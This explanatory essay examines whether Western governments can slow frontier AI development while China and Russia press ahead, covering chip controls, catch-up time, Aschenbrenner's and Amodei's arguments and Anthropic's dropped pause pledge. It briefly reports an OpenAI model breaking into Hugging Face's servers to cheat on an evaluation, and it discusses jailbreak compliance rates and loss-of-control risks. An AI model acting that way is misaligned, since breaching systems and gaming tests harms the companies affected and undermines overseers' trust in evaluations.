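# Can Western governments control AI development if China and Russia press ahead?

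## The question and its premises

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and company rules that limit how developers build and release artificial intelligence (AI). Its sharpest disputes concern frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. American companies make the strongest of these, followed by Chinese companies, so a Western government that considers slowing its own developers must also consider those in other countries.

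The usual objection is that a pause would help rivals. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that there can be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He said companies that wanted to slow down could do so on their own. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the same point about a wider set of rivals in May 2023: "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop? Potential adversaries overseas." Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) named Russia alongside China.

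Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. Western governments can restrain only the developers in their reach.
2. China and Russia are behind, perhaps by years.
3. Both would push on regardless of what the West does.
4. What they built would be less controllable than what Western developers would build.

The conclusion is that Western restraint does not improve safety and may reduce it. But premise 2 fits poorly with the others, because the further behind the rivals are, the longer a Western government can hold its developers back before anyone passes them. Anyone who makes the objection has to believe either that the gap is small or that rivals would close it fast once the leader slowed. Premise 4 is also incomplete, since it compares the rival's system with a Western one without saying how the West would build it. A Western system rushed out to stay ahead might not be much more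 controllable than a Chinese one.

China and Russia also need separate answers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares only the United States and China, on the grounds that they have the best models, most of the research and most of the computing power. The objection includes Russia mainly as a hostile state that would not stop. Russia may well refuse to stop, but that may matter little if it lacks the means to reach the frontier.

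### Three things called control

People use the word "control" for three different relationships in this argument, and often slide from one to another.

A developer controls its AI system if the system acts as the developer intends and the developer can correct or stop it. The developer loses control if either condition fails. For example, in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). Premise 4 concerns control in this sense.

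A government controls its developers if it can make them test, delay or withhold a model. That is the matter of premise 1. Beijing has a good deal of this kind of control: Chinese models must clear government safety and content reviews before release, Hajdari writes. Yet industry observers in the same article describe many Chinese labs as too short of computing power for extensive safety training, and as having put their effort into raw capability instead. A state can have a firm grip on its companies while the companies have a loose grip on their systems. (Unnamed observers are thin support for premise 4, and the Hugging Face break-in was the work of an American model.)

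A state can also influence another state's programme through trade, threats or agreements. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that the West has too little of this influence to matter. The main counterexample is export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making machines or models abroad. In testimony to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If that is right, Washington has some influence over how fast China's programme moves, though this doesn't let it decide what Beijing wants. Premise 2 is about capability rather than control, but export controls can affect whether it stays true.

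Success at one kind of control does not guarantee success at the others. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop each new level of capability safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A government could achieve capability restraint but waste it if nobody used the time to make safety progress.

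### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust step by step until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Making such a model requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. It also requires data, which is the text, code, images and practice tasks the model learns from, and algorithms, which are the designs and training methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Finally, it requires staff who can invent those methods and keep a training run on many thousands of chips from failing halfway.

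In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in AI development. It is also the easiest one for a government to control, because chips and power lines are physical things that somebody has to sell and install, whereas engineers can take their knowledge of a training method abroad.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between rival powers, divides developers' limited compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In its scenario, developers at full speed use half their compute for capability research and 5% for safety research. A lab could therefore slow down without switching anything off, by moving chips from capability research to the other two uses, and keep earning money.

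Governments could in principle buy all of this, but companies got there first because investors and customers pay for the chips and the people who know how to use them work for the companies. The American government has more often been a customer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions a $249 million Defense Department deal for the company Scale in 2022. China's leading models also come from companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named AI companies themselves as a risk because they "control large datacenters, train frontier models" and know best how to use them. A government that wants to slow frontier AI development therefore has to restrain companies it does not own, and has to rely largely on those companies to learn what they are developing.

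### Lag and catch-up time

"Six months behind" can refer to lag, meaning that the leader had the follower's current capability six months ago. It can also refer to catch-up time, meaning that the follower would need six months to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped now.

Two imaginary labs, A and B, are scored on capability. A stands at 160 and has been gaining 10 points a month. B stands at 100, which A passed six months ago, so B lags by six months. B has also been gaining 10 points a month, 5 from its own research and 5 from picking up what A has already worked out. If A stops advancing, B will have less left to pick up as it gets closer. If that half of B's progress shrinks in proportion to the gap, B will need a little over eight months to cover the 60 points, compared with twelve on its own research alone.

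The borrowed half is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from leader to follower through papers, released models, staff moves, copying and theft. One channel is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation of its models to Chinese labs, and scaling01 accepts that some of the Chinese gains come from it but adds that no outsider knows how much. Another channel is the open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies, which limits what any government can do about a released model, and China's pre-release reviews do not cover later changes.

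The time a follower needs to catch up can be longer or shorter than its lag. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If the same follower had the leader's compute and was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures are assumptions and their consequences, not measurements of China, and the lag and the 12 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, quoting the lag as the time the West could wait before being caught could overstate or understate that time. For the Chinese models of July 2026, scaling01 estimated a catch-up time some months longer than the lag.

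### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

Policymakers in Washington were receptive to this objection before anyone proposed a pause. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and according to Transformer, it did so partly because it believed that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly anything a person can) would gain irreversible dominance.

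On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, now more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They were concerned with control in the first sense, and said labs were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

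Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, responded within about two weeks, saying in an interview that a pause "will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He thought the dangers might be worse than people were saying, and preferred to let the industry draw up guardrails because so few people in government understood the technology. The organisers had already replied to the point about China in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The claim about catch-up time may have been right, but it defends only a short pause, and the organisers conceded in the same document that the governance measures they wanted would take longer than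 six months.

Others doubted that the pause could ever include all key actors. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate hearing that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible", according to Defense Daily, and pointed to chip controls as a way to delay China instead. Prasad and Welch made the fullest early case against the letter in *AI Race*. They argued that the race has no finish line, so a country's position matters at every moment. Even a passing Chinese advantage could be dangerous, they said, because leaders in Beijing who saw parity and did not expect it to last might decide to move on Taiwan while they could. This argument does not need premise 4, since it would apply even if China's AI were perfectly controllable.

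The Hugging Face break-in reopened the question in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace the industry, which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier models without necessarily stopping it. In September Amodei (2026), the head of a leading lab, supported pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers, but that the extra time would now be well used. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced similar views. Johnson's remark came within days, as did Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy described two ways to win the race: owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or being first to reach superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually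 every task). He thought Amodei's plan endangered both.

The objection is worded much as it was three years ago, but it is now aimed at a different position. Schmidt was answering people who wanted everyone to stop and thought the race beside the point. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the American lead, so the argument is now about the size and kind of that lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to settle the contest. Chinese experts see less of a dispute. Those quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, think both American camps want to contain China. If officials in Beijing agree, they will be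 suspicious of an American offer of joint restraint.

There are four main positions. Johnson and Leavy hold that restraint at home gives rivals the lead. Amodei would use the lead to allow for more caution. A third camp wants limits that also bind rivals. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. A fourth camp thinks the West can regulate without losing. Parrack (2026) reasons in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that America's real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, which slower research would leave largely intact. These positions overlap (Amodei's plan ends with global coordination), so the answers below differ in emphasis.

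| Position | 1. The West can restrain only its own developers | 2. Rivals are behind | 3. Rivals would push on regardless | 4. Their AI would be less controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint hands over the lead | Yes, so limits hurt only the side that adopts them | Yes, but the lead is easy to lose | Yes | Often assumed; a rival's lead is danger enough |
| Use the lead for caution | Yes at first, so start there | Yes, and chip controls can keep it so | Plan as if they will, and test whether they would agree to slow | Perhaps, but Western labs are losing control of systems too |
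| Bind rivals too | True of domestic law; pressure and agreements reach further | Yes, but one-sided restraint uses up the lead | Only without a mutual deal that both can check | Secondary: the race endangers both sides |
| Regulate without losing | Yes, and that is enough to be worth doing | Yes, above all in compute | Perhaps, but pushing on is not overtaking | Unproven, and no reason to neglect control at home |

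## The case that restraint at home hands the lead to rivals

Johnson's worry about losing "our edge" condenses a four-step argument. Advanced AI brings military and economic power. An early lead in it may become a lasting one. Restrictions at home stop only the companies that the government can reach. The leading country also sets the standards that others end up using, so anyone who wants careful standards should want a careful country to lead.

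### Why a lead might be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was about as large as the coalition's, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If AI did speed up weapons research tenfold, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would soon have a military lead of about 20 to 30 years.

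Aschenbrenner doubted that nuclear weapons would protect the country that came second in the AI race. Better sensors might find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage its forces, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had.

Aschenbrenner argued that an intelligence explosion could turn a large lead into a lasting one. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the research even faster. A gap of a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, and the leader might use its superhuman systems to shut down rivals' forces by hacking. A dictatorship that won could also make itself permanent at home, because its robot soldiers and police would always obey and so never join a coup. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know what the right values were and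 wanted a world that could still correct its errors, so his argument did not depend on Western values being better.

On this view, a law that slowed American labs would leave China free to continue developing AI. Aschenbrenner feared that China could steal the key methods or even a finished model, take less care than the Americans, and reach superintelligence first. He thought a treaty would fail because of breakout, in which a party secretly advances after agreeing not to. He argued that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheat gained little by building more, whereas a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive.

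The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, opens by arguing that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set AI standards for the world. David Sacks, then the White House adviser known as the AI czar, said at the launch that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Aschenbrenner pointed to a precedent for the leader setting the rules. Washington offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons, and it backed the offer with military power.

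### Two ideas of winning

People who make this argument disagree about what there is to win. Aschenbrenner had superintelligence in mind. Transformer reports that for Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction".

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he seemed to be thinking mainly of industry. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories, not those engaged in "hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Washington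 Times (2025) highlighted. He also said that AI would never replace human beings, which is hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. But he raised security as well as industry, promising to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities, as Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported.

They can call for opposite policies. Someone who fears that China will reach superintelligence first has reason to keep advanced chips away from it, whereas Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. They also differ on which domestic rules do harm. Rules for ordinary business uses of AI could cost American firms customers while barely touching the few labs at the frontier. The administration went after red tape of every kind. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a copy of the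 Plan with comments by the think tank's researchers, includes instructions to find federal rules that hinder AI and to limit some AI funding for states whose own rules might blunt its effect. (In 2026 Washington turned part of the way back, towards testing and audits.)

Some people who hold this view do not object to slowing down itself. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wanted, but should stop asking for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. Yet in June he had warned that overregulation could cost the United States a lead of only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A six-month delay would help China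 just as much if companies chose it as if a regulator imposed it. Sacks may expect companies to slow down less than a regulator would make them. Or he may object mainly to regulators and cartels, in which case his argument depends little on the race with China.

### How close the rival has to be

The four steps lead to the conclusion only if being first brings a large advantage and a rival is close enough to take it. A leader with no close rival can slow down and still be first. If being first brings little advantage, a country that falls behind can catch up later. Aschenbrenner accepted this for other technologies, writing that the United States could lag in hypersonic missiles or stealth without losing the military balance.

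So he had to show that China could compete, though he rated its models as level with the second tier of American labs at best. He pointed out that China could already make chips that were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and that in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The rest of the gap was in algorithms. He thought the Western advantage there might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expected China to close that gap by stealing the algorithms.

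If China can steal whatever American labs produce, faster labs give it better things to steal, which weakens the case for speed. The remedy is security, which Aschenbrenner himself put first, and a lab can improve its security while developing AI slowly. Security is also the remedy for his fear that North Korea or Iran might steal a finished model. The chapter describes Russia as a country at war in Eastern Europe, not as a contender for superintelligence, so this version of the argument gives little reason to hurry because of Russia.

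The size of the lead matters even if one accepts Aschenbrenner's argument. He thought that safety might require a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion. That would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, which he considered healthy, but between two-thirds and all of the lead that Sacks described. This comparison is rough, because the time a rival needs to catch up can differ from how far behind it is. But Aschenbrenner objects to slowing down without a lead, so if China were years behind, his reasoning would support using some of that time for safety.

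The market-share version of the argument is less sensitive to timing, because nothing irreversible happens when a rival catches up. It is also less clear that a faster frontier wins customers. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and use, although the administration described America as the global leader in models. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, since they already worried about depending on it. A pause at the frontier could still hurt American sales if it lasted long enough for Chinese models to become better than the ones American companies were selling.

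### The risks of racing

The main objection is that racing a rival is more dangerous than the rival itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could lose the race or provoke a war, or that humanity could lose control of what the winner builds. They doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

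Rendall and colleagues see several routes to war. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might let a machine decide whether to launch. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage also has a motive to attack first. Rendall and colleagues are unsure how strong that motive would be, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and will hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

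The fear of attack follows from Aschenbrenner's own premise that a lead in AI would be decisive. The more decisive the lead, the more reason China has to stop the United States from gaining it. He conceded this in *Situational Awareness*, calling the early incentives for a first strike "tremendous".

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues argue that developers who ignore safety can move faster than those who don't. A race therefore rewards neglecting safety, leaves less time for safety research and discourages rivals from sharing results. If several states race, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. The paper describes these mechanisms but does not measure how much a race adds to the danger. For the underlying risk, it cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

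Aschenbrenner had already answered much of this. He agreed that a close race is the worst case, and wrote that a lead of two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". He proposed that the United States build a longer lead, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it was plain that the United States would win. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported Trump's similar view that winning would itself help to address the risks.

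Aschenbrenner's answer depends on faster American development widening the lead over China. If China speeds up in response, both countries reach advanced AI sooner, with the same gap between them and less safety work done. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires China not to react as it loses, and the US government to want a safety regime after winning. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and noted that Washington had loosened export controls when he had expected tighter security.

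Rendall and colleagues also write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. That is somewhat too strong, because the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* lists research on controlling AI systems and evaluations of national security risks in frontier models. But neither commits the administration to slowing down. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

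Some invented numbers, which leave out the risk of war, illustrate the disagreement. In this example, racing cuts the chance of China arriving first from 30% to 10%, but raises the chance that whoever arrives first loses control of its system from 10% to 25%. The chance that China wins and keeps control is then 27% with restraint and 7.5% with racing. Racing is the better choice only if such a Chinese victory would be more than about three-quarters as bad as losing control. Aschenbrenner, who feared a permanent dictatorship, might think it would be, but someone concerned about market share could hardly agree.

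### Who has spread the argument

Technology companies have used the race with China for years when they wanted something from Washington. Transformer traces the practice to 2017, when China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety testing of powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments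 on the Action Plan. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which his essay had urged America to build.

The other side has interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and closely linked to Anthropic. Hyams (2026) attacked the race framing in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* while sitting on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails.

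Companies can profit from saying things that are true, so their motives don't settle whether the argument is right. Anthropic has cited the rivalry to ask for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has cited it to ask for looser ones. The lobbying record is a reason to discount unsupported claims from people with something to sell, such as Altman's about the Manhattan Project, and to give little weight to how often the argument comes up. It is also a reason to check who the outside experts are. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration wasn't exaggerating the race or its importance, but its quotation about an "AI arms race" came from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm.

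## The case for using a lead to make room for caution

Amodei agrees with Johnson that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. In a 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, he called that argument "absolutely correct". But he also thinks that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need time and care, whoever builds it. He proposes lengthening the American lead first and then using part of it to go carefully.

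A country can lengthen its lead by building faster or by holding its rival back. Aschenbrenner put most of his hopes in building faster. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some of this would be necessary, but that the more a country speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. Holding the rival back doesn't reduce that time, which is why he puts so much weight on denying China chips.

### How chip controls could buy time

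The plan begins with refusing to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei called these the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. The machines matter even more than the chips, because a country that owns them can keep making chips.

Chip controls would reduce Chinese labs' compute but not eliminate it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, some of them smuggled, and that nobody should have expected controls to prevent that. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thought controls could stop purchases on that scale.

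Less compute should mean a longer lag. Labs use chips to train models and to test ideas for training them better, so a lab short of chips finds fewer improvements. Anthropic expects this handicap to grow as AI models do more of the research, because running those models also takes chips.

The leader can then use some of the extra time. Amodei gave the example of a two-year lead, of which the United States might spend six months making its systems safe. It would still be ahead, though how far would depend on how fast China advanced in the meantime. No law binds both the United States and China, but one law can bind all American companies, so they could slow down together.

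### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the contest might stand in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. In the second, Washington has left loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling cheap models and data centres abroad.

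Anthropic bases its confidence in the first scenario on hardware. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover new production by two companies, so they leave out the American chips that Chinese labs smuggle in, rent abroad or already own. Anthropic also cites a broader estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector if Washington strengthened its controls.

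In May Anthropic put the American labs' lead at "at least several months", which is shorter than their much larger supply of hardware might suggest. It blamed Chinese labs for getting hold of American chips and for copying American models through distillation. Federal prosecutors had charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also legally rent American chips in Southeast Asia, because the law covers sales but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that loophole, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill. The lead may also be short because good engineers can do more with fewer chips than Anthropic assumes. If so, cutting off the chips and stopping the copying would lengthen the lead by less than the company expects.

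Anthropic asks Washington for three things:

- **Tighter chip controls.** These would cover smuggling, foreign data centres and chip-making equipment, with more money for enforcement.
- **Action against distillation.** Congress would make clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and labs would share information about it with each other and the government.
- **Support for exports of American AI.** The aim is for other countries to build on American chips and models before Chinese ones become established.

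None of this slows an American lab. Anthropic argues that a lead would improve safety indirectly, because a comfortable lead should relieve the pressure to rush releases and avoid regulation. The company also argues that Chinese labs take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The DeepSeek test measures how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its developer can control it. Anthropic does not say how much of a 12-to-24-month lead labs should devote to safety, or who would make them do it.

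### Amodei's coalition and his terms for a slowdown

In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further on domestic rules. He proposes that developers of models above a certain amount of compute would have to submit them to outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block the release of models that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to US aircraft regulation.

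Abroad, Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Joining would become steadily more attractive, and staying out less so, until ideally every country was a member. China could join in principle, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and he considers China's government the one most likely to practise it. China would therefore probably stay out. The essay contains no terms for a mutual slowdown with a country outside the coalition.

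His view on a pause has changed a lot. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that two competing superpowers would pause only if they saw compelling evidence that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation, and that people who wanted a pause should make finding such evidence their first task. In January 2026 he still called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because nobody could make authoritarian countries stop. He thought denying them chips would allow a "slight moderation" at most.

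By June, Anthropic was saying that a real pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In September, Amodei set out a pacing plan in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

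Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned AI agents might do. He now thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That is much longer than the six months in his 2025 example, and it could use up the whole lead that Anthropic hopes for. The longer the slowdown he wants, the more he needs China to slow down too, rather than relying on chip controls alone.

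Russia plays little part in this argument. Amodei's two policy essays mention it because of the war in Ukraine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers undemocratic countries other than China less of a danger, since most have no company that makes frontier models. He worries more that such a government might seize a large data centre on its territory and run someone else's model there.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead

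A long lead over China doesn't help an American lab whose closest competitor is another American lab. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI could pass it well before any Chinese company did. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

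Anthropic's change of policy is evidence for this objection. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

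Anthropic (2026) officially gave three reasons for the new policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. For example, RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds non-binding public safety goals and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

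These are serious reasons, but they don't remove the problem. A company that had built its reputation on caution decided it could not promise to pause alone. Chip controls would not have helped, because its closest competitors were American.

The decision came up again when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the organisers also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN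 #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

The signatories agree that Anthropic is reckless, but not on what it should do instead. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence threatens everyone's life. Some run their own AI companies.

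Soares, writing as So8res (2026), made a more specific argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. AI executives say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. Soares was unsure whether this argument could justify building superintelligence, but he said that anyone who relied on it had an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that made it necessary.

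Anthropic had given its main answer before the statement appeared. In June it argued that a pause by one lab would change which lab led without producing the wider deliberation the situation called for, according to Quartz (2026). In September it committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, the embedded evaluators, without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require the same of them. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic should simply stop. It is a weaker defence of the February change, because a company can ask for a law that binds everyone and still keep its own promise in the meantime.

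The plan therefore depends on Washington both denying China chips and regulating AI at home. Without regulation, American labs may use the longer lead to race each other, and regulation without chip controls would use up a short lead, as Johnson fears. Amodei admitted in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both proposals. That month the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (interview in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

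### Whether denying chips backfires

Denying China chips could make it build its own sooner. Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip-independence programmes years before the controls, and that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imports would slow them down. This shows that Beijing would have pursued chip independence anyway. It is less convincing about Chinese companies, which might well have kept buying Nvidia's chips if they could, leaving Huawei with fewer customers to learn from.

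Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thinks that will be too late to matter, because he expects the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

Denying China chips could also make it less willing to agree to anything. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to withhold chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic expects the opposite effect in the long run, arguing that a large lead would give Washington leverage in safety talks.

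Leverage works only if Washington is willing to offer something in return. Chips are the obvious offer, but Amodei would sell them only to coalition members, and China could not become one without changing how it governs. He could argue for keeping the controls to gain time without China's consent, or for trading some of them away for a mutual slowdown, but it would be hard to do both with the same chips.

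### If superintelligence is not near

The controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, send customers to Huawei and worsen relations with Beijing, no matter when superintelligence arrives. But their main benefit is temporary. Amodei wrote in January that denying China chips could hold it back for no more than a few years, because after that it would make its own. If superintelligence were 15 years away, the controls might have lost most of their effect by the time the lead mattered.

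Amodei says he would refuse to sell chips to China even then. He argues that China is determined to build its own industry, so sales would not make it dependent on American technology and would only help it in the meantime. That is a good answer to the claim that sales would keep China dependent, but it doesn't show that the controls would still provide a lead 15 years later, when developers needed time for caution.

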